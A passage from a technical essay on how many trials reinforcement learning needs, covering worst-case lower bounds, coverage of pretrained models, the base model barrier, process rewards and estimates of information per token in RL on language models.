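In 2023, Kane and colleagues proved a much stronger result from a stronger assumption. If the *randomised exponential time hypothesis* is true, the computing time must grow roughly exponentially in d^(1/4) or H^(1/4), whichever is smaller. The hypothesis is that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables, even one that makes random choices, needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0.

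The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm for 3-SAT that is faster than the hypothesis allows. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. For every positive c, this exponent is below cn once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that the company's model found the core algorithm without human input. A computer has checked the proofs of both results, and a month later Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation. The randomised version of the hypothesis is also false, because it covers algorithms that make no random choices, including these two.

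The 2023 theorem is still a valid deduction, but its premise is false, so we can no longer conclude anything from it. The same is true of a secondary result in the 2022 paper, which used the same hypothesis. The main 2022 result is unaffected, since the new algorithms are still much slower than polynomial time and don't imply that NP = RP. The statistical bounds of Du, Weisz, Wang and their colleagues are also unaffected, because those bounds don't depend on any assumption about computation.

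None of this makes the RL problems of the 2023 paper easy. A slightly weaker assumption, such as that 3-SAT needs at least 2^(n^0.99) steps, is compatible with the published running time and should yield a slightly weaker version of the theorem. The refutation matters a great deal for what theorists can prove, but it has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

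### Conditions that make learning feasible

The exponential bounds disappear under several further assumptions, most of which let the learner apply experience from one situation to others. One is that the environment's transitions, as well as its values, are linear in the features, so the learner can predict where an unfamiliar action leads from where similar actions led. Another is that the value of every policy, including bad ones, is linear in the features. With a simulator, the learner can then evaluate its current policy by regression, improve it a little and repeat. Weisz and colleagues note that this works even with small errors in the representation, as long as the final policy is allowed to fall short of optimal by about √d times the error. Reducing the shortfall to about the size of the error itself again takes exponentially many trials.

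Wang and colleagues give two conditions under which an agent without a simulator can learn from a feasible amount of trial and error, provided that Q\* is linear and the best action has a clear advantage. The first is that no policy has nearly all its losses in a few rare states. The second is that the features the agent encounters follow a distribution that extreme values don't dominate, such as a bell curve. Their game of rooms violates both conditions because the most important events happen in states that the agent almost never reaches.

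The learner can also get help from outside the environment. Some algorithms have polynomial guarantees if the learner begins its episodes in a good mixture of states, including those an expert would pass through. On the lock, some episodes would begin with 19 turns already correct, some with 18, and so on. The learner could then learn the turns in reverse order, with about ten tries for each. Du and colleagues also point out that imitation learning needs exponentially fewer samples than RL on some of their hard problems.

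Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, looked for a single quantity behind this long list of conditions. They call it the *decision-estimation coefficient*. The learner has a current guess M̄ about how the world works, while the truth is some model M from a known set of candidates. The learner picks a probability distribution p over policies, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst possible M. The coefficient is

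min over p, max over M, of the average of [ loss(π, M) − γ × D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ]

with policies π drawn from p. The loss is the difference in reward between the best policy for M and policy π. D² measures how different the observations from running π would be under M and under M̄. It is 0 if they would look identical and 2 if the learner could tell them apart with certainty. The number γ sets how much loss the learner will accept in return for information. If the coefficient is small, the learner can always choose policies that either perform well or show that its guess is wrong. If it is large, the learner may perform badly and find out nothing.

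The silent lock is a case of the second kind. Here the guess M̄ is that the lock is broken and no combination opens it, while in truth one of N = 10²⁰ combinations does. The learner can do no better than pick combinations uniformly at random. It then loses nearly the whole reward on average, and it observes something that contradicts its guess only with probability 1/N. The bracket averages 1 − (1 + 2γ)/N, which stays close to 1 until γ is around 10¹⁹. If the lock instead rewards each correct turn, a random first turn contradicts the guess one time in ten, and the average drops to about 1 − γ/5, which reaches zero at γ = 5.

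Foster and colleagues proved that the coefficient limits how well any algorithm can do. They also gave a general method whose total loss is at most roughly γ times the logarithm of the number of candidates once the coefficient is negligible. For the lock with rewards, this bound is about 5 × 46 = 230, ignoring constants, close to the 200 episodes from the direct count. The coefficient also reproduces the exponential bound for linear Q\* and the much smaller bound for the version without randomness, and it includes several earlier conditions for efficient learning as special cases.

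The coefficient's upper and lower bounds match best when the learner models the environment explicitly, and less well when it only estimates values. Finding the right distribution p may also take too much computation. The most serious limitation is that someone has to specify the set of candidate models, and nobody knows how to write down a set that contains a model of the actual world and few others.

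### From the worst case to actual tasks

All these lower bounds are worst-case results, and an actual task can be far easier. AlphaZero learned Go from a reward for winning, even though Go has far more positions than anyone could visit and a bound that grows with S would make learning it infeasible. Go must have structure that the hard environments lack, although no theorem identified that structure in advance.

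Du and colleagues argue that their bounds are "not pathological", because almost any set of features is compatible with a hard environment. This is a good reason not to expect better features alone to solve the problem. It is much weaker evidence that hard environments are common, since the argument finds one hard environment for each set of features and doesn't show how many easy ones there are. People also design many of the tasks they care about, and they tend to build in signs of progress. Real locks sometimes give such signs too, because people can feel a slight change in resistance when one wheel is right, which turns the silent lock into the easy one.

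The theorems are a bigger problem for overly broad arguments. Silver and colleagues allowed for exceptions to their conjecture about learning from reward in rich environments. The results on linear features show that these exceptions include environments with a short, exact description, almost all of which the learner knows in advance. A defender of the conjecture therefore has to say which properties of the real world let an agent learn from a feasible number of trials. Richness is not enough, because a rich environment can also contain many dead ends.

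Some real tasks closely resemble the silent lock. A long mathematical proof with one wrong step is wrong, and a checker that reports only pass or fail gives the same result for a nearly correct proof as for nonsense. When people succeed at such tasks, it is usually because they don't start by choosing steps at random. The bound of Aᴴ/2 episodes assumes that every combination is equally likely at the start. A learner that already gives the right position a probability of one half at each turn opens the 20-turn lock in about a million episodes on average, without extra rewards or a window.

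## Theorems on starting from demonstrations or a pretrained model

If a learner chooses the right position with 80% probability at each turn, instead of 50%, it opens the 20-turn lock in 0.8²⁰ of its episodes, or about 1.2%. It then needs about 87 episodes on average, compared with about a million. The lock gives no more feedback than before and the learner explores no more cleverly, but it starts with better guesses. The average still grows exponentially with the number of turns, so at 80% per turn, a 100-turn lock takes about five billion episodes.

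Theorists measure such a head start with the *coverage coefficient*:

C = max over x and y of π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

Here x is a prompt and y a response, π_ref is the starting policy, and π\* is the best policy training could reach. A low coefficient is good. For the lock, π\* always enters the right combination, so C is 1/0.8²⁰, or about 87. If a prompt has many correct responses and π\* keeps their relative probabilities from π_ref, the ratio is 1 divided by π_ref's total chance of a correct response. C is therefore roughly the number of attempts the starting policy needs for its first success on the hardest prompt.

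### Copying an expert

A learner can get a good starting policy by copying an expert. The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. A single demonstration is enough to learn the lock's combination. But most tasks vary from one episode to the next, so the learner has to generalise and will sometimes be wrong.

Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that errors in imitating an expert can compound. Suppose a driving program earns 1 point for each step on the road and chooses the right action 99.9% of the time in the situations an expert driver meets. Its first mistake takes it off the road, where the expert never went, and it earns nothing more. On average, it loses about 4.9 of the 100 available points on a 100-step drive and 18.8 of 200 on a 200-step drive. In general, a program with an error rate of ε per step can lose a total of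 order εH² over H steps, even in an environment with only three states.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the errors often needn't compound in this way. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state and its policy is one of |Π| candidates. With n demonstrations and a total reward between 0 and R, the imitator falls short of the expert by at most

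8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps doesn't appear. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, 99% confidence and a total reward of at most 1, about 560,000 demonstrations bring the imitator within 0.01 of the expert, whether an episode has 20 steps or 20,000. If the learner can instead earn up to 1 at every step, then R = H and the bound grows in proportion to H, which is still much better than H².

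The improvement comes partly from the training penalty. Ross and Bagnell's penalty counts wrong actions, while the newer result uses the logarithmic penalty from next-token prediction. Summed over an episode, this penalty measures how low a probability the imitator assigns to the whole demonstration, so training fits entire episodes and not just separate steps. The proof then considers the chance that the imitator and expert ever disagree during an episode. This chance is the same whichever of them is driving, because they are in the same states until they first disagree. An imitator that rarely disagrees with the expert when the expert drives will therefore rarely leave the road when it drives on its own.

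The result requires the imitator to use one rule throughout the episode, as a language model does when it applies the same network to every token. If the imitator has to learn a separate rule for each step, the factor of H² can return. The candidate policies must also include the expert's, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network that imitates people. If the expert's choices are partly random, the shortfall may shrink only with 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Human writers are experts of this kind, since the same writer could continue most sentences in several ways.

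When Foster, Block and Misra trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of an Atari player, longer episodes did not make the imitators worse relative to the experts. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

### An expert who answers questions

Recorded demonstrations contain only what the expert chose to do. In *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) studied an expert who can also evaluate actions. In any state the learner reaches, this expert reports the total loss that would follow each available action if the expert took over afterwards.

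Their main example is a tree in which the learner goes left or right at each level and receives a random penalty at the bottom. If the tree has S states, any RL algorithm loses a total of at least order √(SN) over N episodes compared with the best path. With the expert's reports, the total loss is at most of order ln S, however many episodes there are, because the expert's first answer rules out half of the tree, the next rules out half of what remains, and so on. For a tree with 20 levels and a million episodes, the two totals are roughly a million and 14, ignoring constants. If the reports are noisy, the loss grows with √N again but still depends only logarithmically on S.

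The experiments included Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum that the learner must swing upright. A randomly initialised network almost never earned any reward within 200 steps, and ordinary RL failed to improve in six of ten trials. The learner with an expert ended up 5.8% better than its imperfect expert. It could do so because it learned to choose the action with the lowest reported cost, even when the expert would have chosen differently.

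Sun and colleagues' exponential gap depends on an expert who reports how every alternative would turn out. In their tree, a single recording of an optimal expert would also reveal the best path, but nothing about the other branches. Most human text resembles the recording, because it contains far more actions, such as moves, proofs and replies, than statements of how every alternative would have turned out.

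### Few rewards, many samples

A model that has learned to predict human text can serve as the starting policy for RL. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) asked how good this base model has to be. The answer depends on whether the aim is to limit the number of responses the learner generates or the number for which it requests a reward, which may require a human judge or a slow test.

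They assume that training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from the base model. They also assume that the best policy belongs to the *linear-softmax* family:

π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩ / β)

The features φ are d numbers that describe a response, and θ is a list of d unknown weights. Training multiplies the base model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on its weighted features. The assumption implies that differences in reward between responses to the same prompt are also linear in the features, so we can learn a good deal about the rewards for some responses from the rewards for others.

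Under these assumptions, coverage is not necessary for learning from few rewards. An existing method called XPO, which deliberately tries informative responses, needs a number of reward queries of order

d² × ln(1/δ) / ε²

to come within ε of the best policy. C doesn't appear, so in principle a very poor base model would do. But nobody knows how to carry out XPO's calculations efficiently.

For the amount of generation, there is a lower bound. In this framework an algorithm can't list all possible responses. It has to request samples from a *sampling oracle*, and it learns a response's features only after sampling that response. A weak oracle supplies samples from the base model, and a strong one from any policy in the family. Even with the strong oracle, the number of samples an algorithm needs in the worst case is at least of order

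min { C, exp(R_max / β) }

where R_max is the largest possible reward. (The full theorem also requires d to be large enough, and exempts algorithms that request rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses.) The exponential term reflects the penalty for moving away from the base model, which keeps C from exceeding exp(R_max/β). With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.1, that ceiling is about 22,000.

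The proof uses a single prompt with one good response, which the algorithm has to find. It can search for weights θ that make this response likely, but the number of guesses this takes is exponential in the number of weights, d. Otherwise, it has to draw about C responses from the base model to find the good one. A better rule for choosing which responses to test doesn't help, because the algorithm can't test a response it has never produced.

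Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi also designed an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that gets by with few rewards and needs a number of samples that is polynomial in C. It works in two phases:

1. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but requests rewards only for a pair whose features differ in a way that earlier pairs don't cover. Since there are only d features, a limited number of pairs is enough, however many it draws.
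2. It estimates θ from the observed differences in reward. It then draws more responses from the base model and keeps each with a probability that rises exponentially with its estimated reward, ignoring estimates that the first phase didn't pin down. It requests a reward for the response it keeps, updates the estimate and repeats.

The number of reward queries doesn't depend on C, but the number of samples does. SpannerSampling never changes the base model, so each response from the finished policy still takes about C draws from it. That is feasible when C is 87, but when C is a million, each response would take a very large amount of compute.

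The paper also contains a theorem that methods like XPO, which explore only with policies from the linear-softmax family, can't be efficient in both rewards and computation. Like the 2023 theorem of Kane and colleagues, it assumes the randomised exponential time hypothesis, so it has lost its premise too. The lower bound on samples and the guarantee for SpannerSampling don't use the hypothesis, so they still hold.

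Coverage of single tokens can be far better than coverage of whole responses. A policy that is right 80% of the time at each turn has a coefficient of only 1.25 per turn, but 87 for the whole 20-turn lock. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi describe a second algorithm whose running time depends on the coefficient per token. It works backwards from the end of the response and can restart from any unfinished response. It requires a stronger assumption, that the features describe how promising each unfinished response is as well as how good the finished ones are. Having such features already removes much of the difficulty of a silent lock.

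### The base model barrier

In practice, developers train language models with *policy gradient* methods, which raise the probability of the tokens in rewarded responses. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, calculated how many rewards these methods need. In their model, each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is N tokens long, with k possible tokens at each position. They again keep the features fixed, and they assume that some set of weights scores the correct next token above every other by a margin of at least γ whenever the response so far is correct.

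Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α. To bring the chance of failure down to ε, a policy gradient method needs a number of reward queries of order

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

ignoring logarithms. With α = 1.2%, ε = 1% and γ = 0.1, that is about 19,000. This figure assumes that the learner can try the same prompt repeatedly. If it gets only one attempt per prompt, the two terms multiply instead of adding, and the number rises to about 870,000.

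In the method with repeated attempts, the current policy first answers the prompt. If the answer is wrong, the learner draws more responses, half from the base model and half uniformly at random, until it finds a correct one or reaches a limit. If it finds one, it adjusts the policy to make that response more likely. This update is the same as training on a demonstration, except that the learner had to find the demonstration itself. The term 1/α comes from the attempts needed to find it.

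If the base model does no better than chance on a prompt, α is about k^(−N) and the search takes exponentially many attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call such prompts *off-support*. Their effect on the average error depends on how common they are. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of at most 10⁻¹² on the hardest 5% of prompts, training can reduce the average error to about 5% with relatively few queries, but reducing it much further takes on the order of 10¹² queries or more.

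Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu proved that no method of pretraining on a limited number of examples can guarantee at least a modest chance of success on every prompt. In their setting, n labelled examples are enough for an average error of about 1/(γ²n). In the worst case, the base model does no better than chance on the prompts that make up this remaining error, so RL can't reduce it much without exponentially many rewards, a limit called the *base model barrier*.

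The barrier is a worst-case result. RL can still improve a base model a great deal if the model has a 1% chance of solving many problems and few problems are hopeless for it. But the barrier means there is no general guarantee that rewards for final answers will make up for whatever pretraining missed.

### Rewards for each step

Everything in the barrier result so far concerns an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the finished response. Suppose the learner can instead check after each token whether the response is still correct. With this *process reward*, it can find the first token, keep it, find the second and so on, like someone who opens a lock that gives a reward after each correct turn. The number of queries drops to at most order

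(N × k + 1/ε) / γ²

For 128 tokens with 32 options each, N × k is 4,096, while the k^N of the outcome reward is more than 10¹⁹².

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu trained a small linear model on a synthetic task of this size. The prompts came in 32 clusters, and for four of these clusters the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹². Training with outcome rewards left that probability at practically zero for all four, while training with process rewards raised the average probability across them.

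This is a strong argument for using process rewards where they are available, but the theorem's rewards are unusually informative because they show whether the learner is on the way to the correct response. A program that checks mathematical proofs can confirm that each step is valid, but a valid step may not bring the proof any closer to the desired result. Developers can train a second model to judge progress, but that model will sometimes be wrong, while the theorem assumes that the judgments are always correct.

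*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) summarizes Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) as showing that, in some settings, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step-by-step supervision, up to a factor polynomial in the length. This is compatible with the previous result, though it looks like the opposite conclusion, because the two results concern different resources. A set of complete responses with their outcomes can contain enough information to work out a reward for each step, but the learner still has to search for a good response, and may still have to consult a real or estimated reward exponentially many times.

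### Making rare demonstrations common

The barrier limits what RL can do with a very poor base model, but RL can be very quick when the base model has seen a few good demonstrations. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies this case with the *parity* problem. The input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. This answer is very hard for neural networks to learn in one step, because flipping the sign of any one number reverses it. It is easy to learn if the training text includes the running product after each number.

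A share p of the training examples included these steps, and the rest gave only the answer. After training on next-token prediction, the model imitated both kinds, writing a long, correct solution with probability p and otherwise a short answer that was right half the time. But when it always chose the most probable next token, it wrote the steps only if p was above about one third.

The threshold follows from a short calculation. A long solution begins with the first number of the input, and so does half of the short answers. Once the model has written that number, the probability that it is in a long solution is

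p / (p + (1 − p)/2)

which is greater than one half only if p is greater than one third. Below that, the most probable next step is to stop.

RL increases the proportion of long solutions. Suppose the model trains in each round only on its own correct responses. All the long solutions are correct but only half the short ones are, so each round doubles the odds of a long solution. If 1% of the examples include the steps, six rounds raise the share of long solutions above one third. If one in a million does, it takes 19 rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear model. RL after prediction learns parity in a polynomial number of steps as long as p isn't exponentially small in d.

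Their experiments with transformers, the networks behind current language models, matched this result. With 50 numbers and p = 25%, a model trained on nearly 13 million examples still did no better than guessing when it chose the most probable token at each step. After a brief period of RL, it was always right, and its responses had grown from one token to 50.

So RL can achieve what prediction alone can't with a reasonable amount of data, at least if we judge a model by its most probable response. But the pretrained model already wrote correct solutions in a quarter of its samples. RL only had to reinforce the one that worked of two kinds of response the model already produced, and the coverage coefficient was at most 4. Without those correct solutions, RL would have done far worse. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained models to multiply seven-digit numbers, with the intermediate steps shown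 in only 10% of the examples, the models never learned to write out the steps during pretraining, and RL then failed too.

They also tested Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, on school mathematics. They first trained it on examples of which only 5% included the reasoning. RL then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model trained on examples that all included the reasoning. With more RL, its accuracy rose further and its responses no longer resembled the examples it had been trained on. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that it was drawing on its original pretraining. If so, this is another case of good coverage, though the source of that coverage is harder to inspect.

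### Which steps a final reward can teach

RL can easily learn parity when the model has seen worked solutions. Without them, the learner has to work out which steps to take from a reward for the final answer. Barzilai and colleagues examined when this is possible. Their model already has a set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each of S steps. It generates responses until some are correct and then trains on those.

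For each skill at each step, they define the *task-advantage ratio*:

ρ = P(correct answer | the model uses this skill) / P(correct answer | it uses another)

Training makes the skill more likely on average if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. Suppose that at every step the right skill has a ρ of at least 1 + a, for some fixed a > 0, and every wrong skill has a ρ below 1. Then the model learns the whole sequence in a number of updates proportional to S², up to logarithmic factors. It needs more updates if a, or the initial probability of any right skill, is small.

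Some problems have no such advantage. Suppose the answer is the product of a secret selection of the input numbers, and the model has to decide for each number whether to include it. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so a correct decision about one number helps only if every other decision is also right. For d numbers, a is therefore 1/2^(d−1), or about one in 500,000 for d = 20. If each wrong step halves the chance of a correct answer, whatever happens at the other steps, a is at least 1 for any number of steps. Barzilai and colleagues argue that ordinary reasoning problems are more like this second case, because language models often reach a correct answer despite some mistakes.

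The quadratic result counts updates but not the failed attempts between them. For the silent lock, a wrong turn never leads to success, so ρ is infinite and the theorem implies fast learning, but a learner that guesses at random still needs 10²⁰ attempts for its first success. The forgiving problem also gets harder with length. If the model starts with a 50% chance of choosing the right skill at each step and each mistake halves the chance of success, an attempt of S steps succeeds with probability 0.75^S. That is about 0.3% for 20 steps and about 3 in 10 trillion for 100.

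RL can also reinforce a worse answer because it is sometimes correct. In another example from the paper, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits. Writing 1 twice is always correct, and writing 2 twice is correct only when the prompt is 1. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each position. When it writes a 1, it succeeds with probability p, because the other digit must also be 1. When it writes a 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because the other digit must also be 2 and the prompt must be 1. If p starts below one third, RL therefore favours 2, and the model ends up right half the time. If p starts above one third, the model ends up always right. The reward and training method are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends only on the starting model.

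### How closely language models resemble these models

Most of these theorems assume fixed features, which roughly corresponds to training only the last layer of a network. In practice, RL usually changes the other layers too. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi cite some evidence that fine-tuning a large model behaves much like adjusting weights on fixed features, and Barzilai and colleagues give a similar defence for small changes to a network. The approximation is plausible for a short period of RL but less so for a long one, during which the model may form new features that make hard prompts easier.

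Assuming a single correct response exaggerates the barrier. Most questions have many acceptable answers, each of which can be worded in many ways, so the relevant α is the total probability of all of them. Real language models can also correct their mistakes, whereas in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theoretical model one wrong token makes the whole response wrong. For both reasons, multiplying per-token probabilities can greatly underestimate a language model's chance of success.

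Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu looked for the barrier in Alibaba's language model Qwen3-8B. They gave the base model and the post-trained version 64 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Post-training raised the success rate on many problems, but neither version ever solved the hardest ones. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about an even chance of failing 64 times in a row. Pass@k experiments with many more attempts are a better test.

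The most important difference may be that real training uses many problems of varying difficulty, whereas the lower bound of Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi uses a single prompt, so the learner can't benefit from other problems. Suppose a learner has an 80% chance of getting each turn of a lock right. It will open a five-turn lock in about one attempt in three, but a 20-turn lock in only 1.2% of attempts. If practice on five-turn locks raises its chance per turn to 95%, and this skill carries over to longer locks, it will open the 20-turn lock in 36% of attempts. Success on a hard problem therefore depends on the model's coverage when it attempts that problem, which may be much better than the base model's. How much better depends on whether the skill carries over, which the theorems don't establish and experiments would have to test.

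## Estimates of how much a reward teaches per unit of compute

The lower bounds above concern the hardest problem in a class. A cruder calculation, which works for any task, divides the information a learner receives, in bits, by the computation it uses to get it. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying the right combination among the lock's 10²⁰ takes about 66 bits.

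### Bits per episode

If a learner passes a task with probability p and finds out only whether it passed, each episode supplies on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. The first term comes from passes and the second from failures. A learner that sees the right answer receives −log₂ p bits, the same amount as its penalty in next-token prediction.

| Chance of the right answer | Bits from pass or fail | Bits from seeing the answer |
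|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 16.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 19.9 |

If one attempt in a million passed, a pass would carry about 20 bits, but each failure would carry almost nothing. An attempt at the silent lock yields an average of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ bits. Dividing 66 bits by this gives about 10²⁰ attempts, in line with the direct count.

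When a learner is right more than half the time, the reward gives it more information than the correct answer would (0.47 bits against 0.15 when it is right 90% of the time). But a learner that starts from scratch begins with a very low pass rate, where the reward gives it little information. It also spends most of its training at low pass rates if each tenfold improvement takes about as much compute as the last, which is a guess based on how pretraining behaves. Trainers can make each reward more informative by choosing tasks that the learner passes about half the time. A game-playing program that plays against a copy of itself gets such tasks automatically.

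The formula gives a mathematical upper limit on how much any algorithm can learn from the reward. A more finely graded reward can raise this limit. With 32 equally likely grades instead of pass or fail, the limit is 5 bits. The formula doesn't cover other observations, such as the error message an agent sees when it runs a faulty program, which may contain far more than one bit. The usual RL methods for language models make little direct use of such observations, because only the reward determines which responses they reinforce. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) argues that an agent's efficiency with data depends on what information it seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains.

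### Bits per token

For each unit of compute, the information a learner gets is the number of episodes it runs multiplied by the bits it gets per episode. Long episodes reduce the number of episodes, and low pass rates reduce the bits per episode.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates how the length of a model's response affects the information it gains per token in RL. In pretraining, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16 bits, but Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of training, because the next token is fairly predictable once a model has learned to use the context. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it receives a single pass or fail, which provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a skilled person an hour or more, he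 estimates less than one bit per million tokens. At a pass rate of 1%, the maximum falls to 0.08 bits per million.

The episode lengths are partly guesses, because AI companies seldom publish them. Ord based the shorter one on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that wrote 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. For the longer one, he started from tests in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task. That figure includes text the model read, and he guessed that o3 wrote about a million tokens.

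Even with exact lengths, the ratio would compare only how much information a learner could receive, which may be far from how much it learns. Ord acknowledges this, noting that success or failure is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of the information in pretraining data is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment.

A comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team gives some idea of how much the ceiling matters in practice. The AI company Thinking Machines describes the method in its article *On-Policy Distillation*. A small model writes its own answers, as in RL, but a stronger model grades every token. The small model started at 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while grading every token raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800, roughly a tenth of the compute. That saving is far smaller than the increase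 in feedback, since the small model received grades thousands of times more often than it would have received rewards. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model, and the method requires that such a model exists.

### How scores rise with more RL

In a separate analysis, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord looked at OpenAI's published charts of its reasoning models' AIME scores against compute on a logarithmic scale. For o1, using 100 times more *inference* compute (the compute spent on answering) raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. In a later chart, scores rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3, which fits this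 estimate.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that these slopes come from a handful of points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and recommends taking the 10,000 "with a grain of salt". The missing numbers matter little because Ord found a version of the o1 chart that shows relative compute. Epoch AI's more serious objection is that methods have probably improved since o1. RL was still a small part of the cost of training then, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient.

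*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for such improvement. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL methods, which differed in how fast they improved a model and in the score at which the model levelled off. For example, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems. According to Epoch AI, the combination of methods the paper recommends has more than twice the slope of a common alternative, though at a much smaller scale than o1. If OpenAI's slope doubled, the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100.

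Ord also estimated that RL would need about a million times more compute to match the gain from one generation of GPT models to the next, which took about 100 times more pretraining. He combined the slopes with older estimates that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more training. This is a very long extrapolation, and nobody has shown that such curves can be extended a millionfold. Khatri and colleagues accurately predicted how a training run of 100,000 GPU-hours would end from its first 50,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found predictions highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

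Ord suggested that the poor slope fits the small number of bits per token. The two results support each other less than they seem to, because a constant inefficiency can't make a slope shallower. The curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted shows why:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the score after RL with compute C, R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If each unit of compute delivered a thousandth of the information, the model would need 1,000 times as much compute to reach any given score, so C_mid would be 1,000 times larger. On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve would shift to the right, but A and B would stay the same, and so would the slope at any given score.

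The slope falls only if the inefficiency grows during training, which could happen if answers get longer. If the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of episodes, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many episodes, which halves the slope if the score depends on the logarithm of the number of episodes. Answers often get longer during RL, but whether this explains OpenAI's charts is conjecture. It would also be only part of the explanation, since Ord's figures imply that RL needs three times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining for the same gain.

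### Why RL on language models can be so fast

If rewards carry so little information, it is puzzling that RL on language models works as quickly as it does. It often makes a model reliable at a task it could barely do, within a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes produces clear gains within ten. (A *step* is one update of the model after a batch of episodes.)

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates how much information DeepSeek-R1-Zero could get from its rewards. DeepSeek trained the model with RL directly on a pretrained base, for 10,400 steps of 512 episodes each. At one bit per episode, that is at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At Ord's rate of 3 bits per token, pretraining supplies the same amount in about 1.8 million tokens, roughly the length of a dozen novels.

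One explanation is that nearly all of these bits concern the task, while most of the bits in a text concern other things, such as the choice between two equally good phrases. A demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so a learner that imitates it has to copy them all. It takes more than one reward to separate the useful features from the rest. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, argue that repeated sampling separates them, because whatever contributes to success accumulates over many attempts while everything else cancels out.

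Suppose a model tries a problem 32 times and checks its work in half of the attempts. It succeeds in 12 of the 16 attempts with a check and in 4 of the 16 without. Typical RL methods subtract the average reward, so each success counts +½ and each failure −½. The attempts with a check add up to +4, which makes checking more likely. If the model also opens half its answers with "First", and this has no effect on success, their total averages 0, with random variation of about 2 in either direction. Over 100 such problems, the total for checking is 400, while the random variation for "First" is about 20.

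Morris and colleagues tested whether RL needs fewer trainable parameters than imitation does. They froze a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 added ones, which control small changes throughout the network. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model scored 91% after RL and 83% after imitating worked solutions. They report its score before training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the size of either change is unclear. The result fits the idea that RL needs fewer trainable parameters, but the two methods also used answers from different sources. In RL the model learned from its own answers, whereas the worked solutions came from elsewhere and may have been in a style that was harder for it to copy.

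### When a small change is enough

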